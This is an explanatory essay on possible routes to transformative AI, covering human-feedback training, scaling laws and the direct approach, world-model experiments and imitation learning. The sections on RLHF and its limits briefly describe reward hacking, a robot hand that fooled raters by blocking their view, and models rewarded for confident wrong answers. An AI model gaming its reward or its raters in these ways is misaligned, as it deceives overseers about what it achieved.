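# Routes to transformative AI other than reinforcement learning from human feedback

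## Human feedback as the baseline, and what counts as another route

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world radically, however it is built. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tied the term to an explosion in scientific and technological research, in which AI systems do the research themselves and pack decades of innovation into months. She also described the most straightforward way she could imagine of building such a system, which relied on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, with rewards based largely on human judgment. She added that other approaches exist and that this one might not work at all.

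Her proposal is a convenient baseline for judging the other routes because it is concrete and uses only techniques researchers already had. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how these systems learn.

### How a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values by gradient descent. Researchers give the network an example of a task, look at the output, and shift every parameter slightly to improve the output on that example. After enough repetitions, the network does well, on average, at that kind of task. The training signal determines which outputs count as better, and it might be the next word of a real document, a person's rating or a passed test.

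In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text that often contains 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens (Nathan Lambert, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model from Meta's Llama family was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush and then the governor of Florida.

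In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, the reward, instead of a correct answer to copy. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose each action. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, such as a game of chess. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ a little below 1. The system has to try a good action before the reward can make that action more likely, so most such systems start from a model that already behaves sensibly.

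Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define. Most people can pick the better of two backflips; few could write the formula. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps. People first evaluate the model's outputs, often by choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to reproduce those evaluations. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

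P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. In the last step reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The second term is needed because the reward model only approximates human opinion. Without this term, training tends to produce answers that score well but read badly. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began.

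### Cotra's proposal

Cotra called her baseline human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. One large network learns many hard tasks at once, through reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. As an example, she imagined a company, Magma, training a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do from a desk with a computer. Alex takes in images of a screen and outputs keystrokes.

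Alex first learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video. It then learns to imitate people by predicting which key someone pressed from what was on their screen. The examples could come from recordings of Magma employees' laptops. After this training, Alex acts roughly as a person at a computer would, whereas an untrained network would type at random. Next, Magma trains Alex with reinforcement learning over many episodes, using a curriculum its engineers design to prepare Alex for the unfamiliar problems of real research. Alex might solve olympiad mathematics problems, with more reward for answers that are faster and closer to correct. It might write software, with reward based on speed, bugs and human reviewers' opinions of the style. For business advice, the reward would depend partly on how promising the ideas sound to people and partly on what happens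 when somebody acts on them.

Each of these techniques was in use by 2022. Cotra thought a team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money to hire a huge amount of human labour could potentially have started right away. The new elements were the range and difficulty of the tasks, the quality of the data and the scale.

Cotra's proposal assumes that "HFDT scales far", meaning that training larger models in this way on more and harder tasks will eventually make them able to advance frontier science on their own, with no other change to the training strategy. She found this plausible enough to examine but said she would not defend it, since her subject was whether such a system would seize power from people. Alex was not her main forecast either. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and systems that learn much of what they know from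 years of use. HFDT is therefore a reference case, and anyone who cites her essay as an argument that human feedback will get all the way to transformative AI is crediting her with an argument she did not make.

A footnote lists the alternatives. Developers could train many small models for specialised tasks and chain them together by hand, use entirely automated rewards, or program transformative AI directly, without any training. Another footnote gives reasons why HFDT itself might fail, which the section "Arguments that none of these routes will suffice" covers.

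### Telling one route from another

Hand-programming is clearly different from HFDT. Fully automated reward is harder to classify because the baseline already includes a good deal of automated reward. Cotra expected developers to combine human feedback with signals such as whether a program compiles, and she accepted that human evaluators might sometimes defer completely to an automatic score, such as the score in a game. She compared this to an employee whose boss decides the rating but bases it largely on sales figures. She kept "human" in the name because she expected human judgment to remain especially important. A company could therefore move away from the baseline by switching one task at a time to automatic checks, without ever deciding to change its approach.

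A training stage can be called RLHF even if no one rates the model's answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, has such a stage. Its developers took prompts from a well-known dataset of human preferences, left out the preferences, and used an existing reward model to score every answer. Human opinion influences this stage only through whatever data that reward model was trained on.

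A more useful test is where a system's abilities come from. *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, a 2022 essay, observes that the same useful subtasks keep recurring in the world, so a capable system must somehow have acquired solutions to them. It then sorts the known ways of acquiring them. In ordinary programming, a person notices the subtask and writes the solution, which becomes unworkable when there are very many subtasks and most are complicated. Imitation borrows solutions that people already have. For example, a model that learns to continue human text picks up arithmetic because "2+2" tends to come before the right answer in that text. Search, which includes evolution and classical reinforcement learning, tries options and keeps what works. Predicting recordings of the world, such as video, produces a model of how things behave, which a searching system can then use to foresee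 the results of its actions.

In this scheme, RLHF can train a system on human judgment or on the consequences of its actions. When raters read an answer and judge that following it would be harmful, they rely on their own understanding, and nobody tries the answer out. The essay likens this to programming, where a person decides what the computer should do. When people instead choose a goal and the system's actions play out in reality or in a simulation, the system learns from the consequences, including those no rater foresaw. Cotra's business-advice task combines both kinds of training.

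The essay implicitly concedes that this classification is awkward when it ends by claiming that all ability goes back to search. People acquired their skills through evolution and experience, which are forms of search, so a model that imitates people relies on search indirectly. Gradient descent is also a search, and every neural network depends on it. The classification still works if it concerns the point at which ability enters the machine. A route is then defined by the training signal that supplies most of the system's ability, even when other signals complete the training.

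### What frontier models learn from now

By this test, human ratings play a supporting role in the models of 2026. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers have changed what they do after pretraining. The standard recipe in 2022 was to train a model to imitate good answers, then train a reward model, then apply reinforcement learning against that reward model. This changed in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which relied mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then train one general model to match the specialists' outputs. DeepSeek's V4, released in April, draws on at least ten specialists. One reason for the change was that mixing mathematics, coding and computer-use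 tasks in a single run eventually improved some abilities at the expense of others. This slightly complicates Cotra's picture of one model mastering everything together, although the process still produces a single model.

Some developers still use human ratings. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names human-preference data as one of three kinds used after pretraining, and Google (2026) repeats the list in a later summary of Gemini's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions synthetic data from its earlier models and material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work, but has no separate entry for ratings. None of these documents gives the proportions of each kind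 of data. The best available judgment is Lambert's. He writes that computing effort is shifting towards machine-checked rewards, that human preferences are no longer the industry's main focus, and that much of what is still called human feedback now comes from AI.

Which training signal supplies most of the ability is disputed. Lambert thinks that in the earlier recipes the base model sets the limit and later training brings out what is already there. If that also holds for the new, much larger reinforcement learning runs, today's models belong mainly to the text-prediction route. If those runs teach abilities the base model lacked, machine-checked reward could be the main source. Lambert treats this as an open question. Human ratings are not the main source in either case, so the leading developers have already moved some distance from HFDT, though they keep its outward order of prediction,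 imitation and reinforcement.

### Why developers look past human ratings

Ratings require money and attention. Casper and colleagues regard a trade-off between cost and quality as inherent in the method. Budgets are finite, so including long conversations, for example, means giving up some efficiency or some care. The trade-off would presumably be much worse for a research project lasting weeks. Raters also make mistakes because they get tired or bored, and many are paid per example, which encourages them to rush. Some people in such jobs pass the work to a chatbot, so the ratings no longer come from a human.

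Better pay and procedures would make raters less careless, but they would help less when people cannot judge the work. In a 2022 experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. People can also be fooled by appearances. When researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, because this looked the same as reaching for it on a flat image. Training on approval rewards whatever raters approve of, which often includes confident wrong answers.

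The models in those experiments are old, and the error rates may not carry over to newer ones. But the underlying difficulty should grow, since models improve and raters mostly do not. Cotra's baseline partly addresses this by rewarding results. A rater who cannot follow a chip design can still find out how efficiently the finished chip computes. However, results can take a long time to arrive, and a system that learns mainly from them no longer gets its ability from human judgment. Another remedy is to give raters AI assistance, but Cotra left the advanced versions out of her baseline because in 2022 there was no strong evidence that they could help supervision keep up with the model's abilities.

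These problems raise three questions that apply to every route. The first is how high the route's ceiling is, meaning the highest ability it could reach with unlimited data and computing power. For ratings of answers, the ceiling is near the limit of what people can recognise as good, which is above what they can produce themselves. For imitation, *Where do you get your capabilities from?* puts the ceiling at human level "and a bit beyond", since one model can learn from the best people in every field.

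Getting near that ceiling may take more data or reward than anyone can supply. Expert raters have limited time, and text and sufficiently hard problems can run out too.

Another question is whether the route is affordable compared with its rivals, because a method that works can still be too expensive. Evolution produced human scientists, so blind search can clearly reach a high enough level of capability, and the natural world supplied all the selection it needed. But it took billions of years, and no developer will pay for anything like that while a cheaper method is available.

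## Predicting text at ever larger scale

Perhaps the simplest alternative to Cotra's baseline is to keep its first stage, text prediction, and drop most of the rest. Developers would train ever larger models on ever more text until the models predicted it well enough to do research. The case for this assumes that prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, text and computing power, that a model can reach very low error on varied text only by capturing what the text describes, and that developers can apply that understanding to scientific work. The first assumption has much better evidence than the other two.

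### Measuring prediction error

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, its error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average error over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats.

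The loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody could be certain which word follows "She ordered the". Even a perfect predictor would have an average loss equal to the entropy of the text. A real model's loss is this entropy plus a gap that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and only the gap can shrink.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how it shrinks. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

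L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E should correspond to the entropy of the text. The N term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the D term is the error due to its limited training. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, ten times as many parameters divides the N term by about 2.2, and ten times as much text divides the D term by about 1.9, so each further halving of both terms takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

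Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion and that the large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects, which was more than seven points higher. This is good evidence for the premise about falling error, since the prediction came before the model. It also shows better prediction going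 together with better answers to questions that training did not target, though it does not show how low the loss must go before a model can do research.

### Turning loss into a length of text

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to answer that, known as the direct approach. Barnett and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge needs more text than a whole scientific paper contains, the model can write something that passes for a paper. They assume that a model that can't be told apart from competent people is at least as competent as those people.

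In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner, so the model is very hard to distinguish from a grandmaster within any one game, and it probably plays about as well as one.

The mathematics comes from a standard statistical test. The judge starts with even odds. Each token is somewhat more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, and the judge multiplies the odds by that ratio. For an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly, the logarithm of the odds moves on average by the size of the gap with every token. Hence

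tokens needed ≈ ln(required odds) / gap.

Halving the gap doubles the length of text, as Liu, in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, also points out.

For a model with a trillion parameters (N = 10¹²) and 20 trillion training tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³), well within the range that developers now use, the N term is 406.4/N^0.34, or about 0.034, and the D term is 410.7/D^0.28, or about 0.077. Their sum gives a gap of about 0.11 nats per token. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which takes about 41 tokens, or some thirty words. If N and D each grow a hundredfold, which requires 10,000 times as much computing, the gap falls to 0.028 and the judge needs about 160 tokens, roughly four times as many.

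Thirty words can be enough for an ideal judge, who notices every slight statistical oddity, but a person would need more. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence an ideal judge gets from each token by a "slowdown" factor to estimate what a human judge gets. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median of 53 for this factor and puts a typical scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens, so the human column in the table below is the more interesting one.

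| Model and constants | Gap (nats per token) | Ideal judge (tokens) | Human judge, slowdown 53 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10¹², D = 2 × 10¹³, original constants | 0.111 | 41 | 2,200 |
| The same model, re-estimated constants | 0.061 | 76 | 4,000 |
| N and D a hundredfold larger, original constants | 0.028 | 160 | 8,600 |
| The same, re-estimated constants | 0.012 | 390 | 21,000 |

### How far the constants can be trusted

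The re-estimated constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. The original fit turned out to be poor. Hoffmann and colleagues' software had stopped before it reached the best solution, and the printed constants were rounded too heavily. The reported margins of error were also far too narrow: margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new formula is

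L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For the trillion-parameter model this nearly doubles the length of text, from 41 tokens to 76, and for the larger model the length more than doubles. The two formulas also give different losses. With the original constants the trillion-parameter model reaches a loss of 1.80, which is below 1.82, the lowest loss possible for any model according to the new fit.

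Chinchilla's practical advice has held up well. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants support the ratio Chinchilla used, about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined discrepancies of up to 15 per cent in the reported model sizes and found that they barely changed the advice.

The direct approach, however, depends on the size of a small gap at scales far beyond the data, which is harder to predict. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how uncertain that size is. They fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. Over a range extending to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146,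 depending on the set, in the computing needed to reach a given loss. It seems safe to predict that loss will keep falling for some distance, but much less safe to predict when it will reach a particular low value.

### What else the direct approach assumes

Even with perfect constants, the human column depends on the slowdown factor, which nobody had measured. Epoch took its values from an internal poll, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. The trillion-parameter model could fool a human judge for anywhere from 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs (original constants, low slowdown), to 22,000 tokens, or several papers (new constants, high slowdown). Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that would narrow this range, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it.

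The required length is also a guess. Epoch's default range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the view that AI able to produce convincing scientific work would probably be transformative.

The calculation also treats E as the true entropy of text, but E is only the level towards which the fitted curve flattens out. If models of this type make some prediction error that no amount of scale removes, E includes it, so the real gap is larger than the formula implies and a good judge would need less text. Another problem is that the loss measures how well a model predicts human text, so it gives the rate at which evidence builds up when a human is the author. When the model is the author, the rate depends on how improbable its output would be coming from a person. The two rates are close for a very good model, but a model that occasionally writes something no person would write could have a low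 loss and still be identified from little text.

The average gap can also be very small even when a model fails at what matters most for research. Most tokens in a proof are routine, and a model could predict those very well but fail on the few that contain the idea. The constants also come mainly from web pages and books, and Epoch acknowledges that scientific writing may behave differently.

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as a soft upper bound, since being indistinguishable from people is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A program can play excellent Go, for example, in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. In his review, Sempere described the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the computing needed, and thought this should have been clearer. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the 2023 model gave a median date of 2029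 for transformative AI and a 57 per cent chance by 2030. Epoch AI warned that these figures were not its authors' overall view, a warning worth taking seriously because the figures depend heavily on a poll. The method's lasting use is to interpret a small improvement in loss as longer stretches of text without a detectable mistake.

### Whether prediction produces understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known argument that predicting text well requires understanding in a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. He argued that the statistics of text result from the world that produced it, so predicting the next token well means "that you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". An early example came in 2017, when Alec Radford at OpenAI trained a model to predict the next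 character in 82 million Amazon reviews and found that it had also become a state-of-the-art detector of whether a review was positive or negative. The model wasn't trained to detect sentiment, but doing so helps it predict text because an angry review continues differently from a happy one.

Critics reply that a model could predict text well by memorising a very long list of surface correlations. This is hard to settle with ordinary language because nobody can write down everything about the world that internet text describes. So researchers have used small artificial worlds where they know the right answer.

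In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The model was given neither the board nor the rules. One version learned from about 110,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The random-game model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 5.17 per cent for the championship model and 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate on normal games was still only 0.02 per cent when the training data left out every game with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

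They then examined the network's internal activity with probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract a particular fact from it. The best probe got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong 1.7 per cent of the time in the random-game model and about 26 per cent of the time in an untrained one. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. So the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the new board. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have seen in training.

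Later work strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues had needed fairly complex probes, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported simpler, linear representations in the same network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and reported recovering the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

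Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a more sceptical conclusion using a map of Manhattan. They turned the street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, into millions of routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and trained models to predict the next turn. The models did extremely well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path in 97 per cent of new cases.

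Vafa and colleagues argued that such tests are too easy. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are almost never full. A better test is whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. A perfect map would score 1.00. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

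The weakness made the shortest-route model unreliable when it had to take detours. Without detours, 99 per cent of its journeys were valid. That fell to 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal ones, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The random-walk model still completed 74 per cent of journeys when they replaced three quarters of its turns at random.

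*World Modeling in Transformers*, a reply by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), disputes the explanation for these failures. They examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and found a highly faithful map, from which they could read off 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the model's internal position to place the taxi next to its destination, the model made the correct final turn for nearly every intersection they could test. They attribute the failures to errors in how the model tracks its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual journeys the signal for the true position weakens until a similar pattern overrides it. Strengthening that signal made illegal turns much less likely.

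The original test also used longer distances than the model had typically seen in training. The median distance between origin and destination was 32 moves, while training routes typically began nine moves from the destination. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test pairs for this reason, so that a failure to plan a long route would not be mistaken for a faulty map. It also found that deeper networks did substantially better.

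Beckmann and colleagues make a convincing case that the random-walk model contains a good map, but they did not show the same for the shortest-route model, which had the worst scores. The same contrast appears in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to Li and colleagues' networks, the one trained on random games passed and the one trained on championship games did badly. This is a concern for the text-prediction route, because human writing resembles championship play more than random play. People write about what interests them and leave out most of what would happen if somebody did something pointless. However, the random datasets were also much larger, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million in New York and 20 million games against about 110,000 in Othello, which may account for part of the difference.

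So prediction can produce an internal model of the world behind the data, and the network can use it. How reliably this happens depends on how thoroughly the data cover that world. Even a good internal model can fail in unfamiliar situations, and research consists largely of these.

### What a base model can do

A base model already has much usable knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 90 per cent on an advanced high-school microeconomics exam as a base model and 77 per cent after RLHF, although The New Atlantis adds that the two versions did about equally well across a wide range of tests. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that most of what frontier models know still comes from pretraining, and that machine-checked rewards refine how they reason with it. This agrees with Lambert's view of the earlier training recipes.

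Getting that knowledge out is awkward because the user has to write the beginning of a document that the desired answer would continue. A list of solved problems followed by an unsolved one often works. This approach works much less well for a research project. Given the title and abstract of an unwritten paper, a perfect text predictor would produce the sort of paper that usually follows such an abstract, including results from experiments that never took place. It would also make mistakes as often as human authors do. The section on imitation covers whether this kind of learner can do better than the people it learned from.

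This is a problem for the premise that understanding can be applied to research, and for the direct approach in particular. An invented table of measurements can look the same as a real one. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge tools and unlimited time, so a judge could in principle repeat the experiment, but the loss they use is calculated only on the text. The problem is smaller in mathematics and programming, where the text is the result and a reader can check it. In other fields, somebody has to connect the model to instruments and get it to produce true statements rather than merely typical ones. Developers now do this mostly with further training, which moves the model some way from pure text prediction.

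### The supply of text

Larger models need more text, but the supply of human writing is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to begin training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. In a 2022 version of the study, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They chose a later date partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books and articles, and partly because models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

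The larger model in the worked example needs 2,000 trillion tokens, twice the top of that range, so the last two rows of the table describe a model that nobody can train on human text alone. A fairer limit is an infinitely large model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens. The N term disappears, and the D term leaves a gap of 0.036 nats with the original constants or 0.011 with the new ones. To tell the model's text from human text, an ideal judge would need about 130 or 440 tokens respectively, and a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 6,700 or 23,000. On these figures, a shortage of text alone would not keep models from writing a convincing paper of ordinary length, but it would keep them well short of the longest texts in Epoch's range, even with unlimited computing.

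Sutskever drew a stronger conclusion at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, where he said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. In 2025, as quoted by Transformer, he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very big computers. His opinion carries weight because he had done as much as anyone to show that scaling works. But he was judging where the next large gains will come from, and he offered no measurement showing that the returns to pretraining had stopped.

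According to Transformer, scaling was still working so well in 2026 that there was little hard evidence it would stop soon, and most leading researchers expected more data and computing to keep improving frontier models in the near term. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. But current models improve through both pretraining and large reinforcement learning runs, so their improvement does not show how much text prediction contributed. The sceptics' case has the same weakness, because a lab that shifts its money towards reinforcement learning may simply have found a cheaper source of improvement.

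Developers can also extend the supply of training text by having models write more of it, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. There is little public evidence about how much this adds. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, cites a recent published technique in which a language model rephrases passages about knowledge and mathematics. This worked better than repeating the originals. Rephrasing gets more out of existing text, but it does not obviously add new information.

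One theoretical objection to expecting more from synthetic data is that, in standard information theory, processing data cannot create information, so a model's output should contain nothing beyond what went into the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that this misses what a learner with limited computing power can gain. Its example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at board games without learning from human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the standard account almost no information went in, yet the finished network is large and full of useful structure that computation drew out of the rules. The example supports synthetic data in principle, but AlphaZero could use each game's win, loss or draw to determine which moves to learn from. Most generated prose has no such result, so synthetic text is most promising in subjects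 where a program can check the answer.

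## Imitating what people do

Imitation learning trains a model to produce the action that a demonstrator took in the same situation. Cotra's baseline uses it as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. To count as a separate route, it would have to supply most of the system's ability. It is attractive because experts already have the skills and only need to demonstrate them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that people can often demonstrate a task easily, such as grasping an object with a robot hand, when they would struggle to write a reward for it. Imitation also avoids the long trial and error that reinforcement learning needs.

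Text prediction is formally a kind of imitation learning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, whose only effect is to make the text longer. This is close to what really happened in a chat log, where each message was somebody's next action. Most published writing shows what the author ended up with and leaves out how the author got there. A finished proof, for example, omits the week of failed attempts that a recording of the mathematician's screen would include. Published text also contains much that no writer chose, such as the measurements in a results section, so a text predictor, unlike a model that imitates actions, sometimes has to learn what happened in the world as well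 as what a person would do next.

### Behaviour cloning step by step

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. Developers collect demonstrations, each of which is a sequence of situations and actions, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. They split the sequences into situation-action pairs and train a policy π to give each recorded action a high probability, usually by minimising the average of −ln π(a|s), the same error used in text prediction. The policy gets no information during training about what an action was for or whether it worked. Once trained, it picks an action in the current situation, receives the situation that results, and repeats the process.

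For text, the demonstrations might be several thousand questions with answers by skilled writers. The situation is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. In the standard recipe of 2022, training on these demonstrations came straight after pretraining.

For computer use, the set-up is the one Cotra described for Alex, with mouse clicks as well as key presses. Ordinary screen videos show the effects of these actions but not the actions themselves, so developers have to log the keyboard and mouse or train another model to guess from each change on the screen what the person pressed. Mistakes also matter more than in text, because one wrong click can open a different window, and the policy has to continue from there.

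To train a robot by imitation, a person typically steers it by remote control while it records its camera images, its joint positions and the commands it receives. The commands are continuous, such as speeds and angles, so the policy can come close to the demonstrator's action but will almost never match it exactly. That small difference makes robots harder to train by imitation than chatbots.

### Compounding error

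A policy can predict an expert's actions very well on the expert's own recordings and still perform badly when it acts. If a policy driving a car drifts slightly towards the verge, it gets a view of the road that a good driver's recordings hardly contain. It has had little training on such views, so it steers badly and drifts further, to where the view is even less like the recordings. The scaling laws in the previous section don't measure this problem, because they measure error on text that people wrote, not on text that continues the model's own output.

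Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic bound on the damage. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability e in the situations the expert visits, the task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. A mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it, so the extra cost is at most

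e × T × T = eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10, or a tenth of the worst possible total. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be eT, or 0.1. The bound is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, the policy predicts each output from the previous one, so a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake corrects it. For the same e and T, their formula for this case gives an average of about 4.7 wrong outputs.

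In their remedy, DAgger, the expert first demonstrates the task and the developers train a policy on the recordings. That policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the policy should have taken. The developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain, and repeat. The extra cost is roughly ueT, where e is now the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a step or so, u is about 1 and the extra cost is back to 0.1. When nobody can recover, as with a dropped glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues showed that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The drawback for research projects is that experts must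 work through the odd situations an unskilled model gets itself into, and their time is as scarce here as it is for rating answers.

Later theory suggests that plain behaviour cloning is better than its reputation. Foster and colleagues analysed it using the −ln p error, whereas the classic analysis had counted disagreements. They showed that, with enough demonstrations, the policy will reproduce the expert's behaviour over a whole run, and that the number of demonstrations needed need not grow with the length of the run if the total reward stays on a fixed scale. If every step adds its own cost, as in the example above, the extra cost grows in proportion to T for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, which matches what DAgger can guarantee. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert stayed the same or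 shrank slightly as the task got longer.

These results assume that the network can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. The first assumption is a strong one when the "expert" is everyone who has written on the internet, or a person who knows things that aren't on the screen. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when it fails, training on the next token can produce a model that gets worse as the output gets longer, even when the same network with other parameters would not. They proved that every training objective that adds up errors token by token has this weakness. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but they showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can avoid most of it for one simple class of models.

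The problem is worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the extra error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even for a machine that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert's corrections for one would destabilise the other, so a policy that copies them may destabilise the machine it controls. The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the situation and choose one definite action, with or without fixed random noise.

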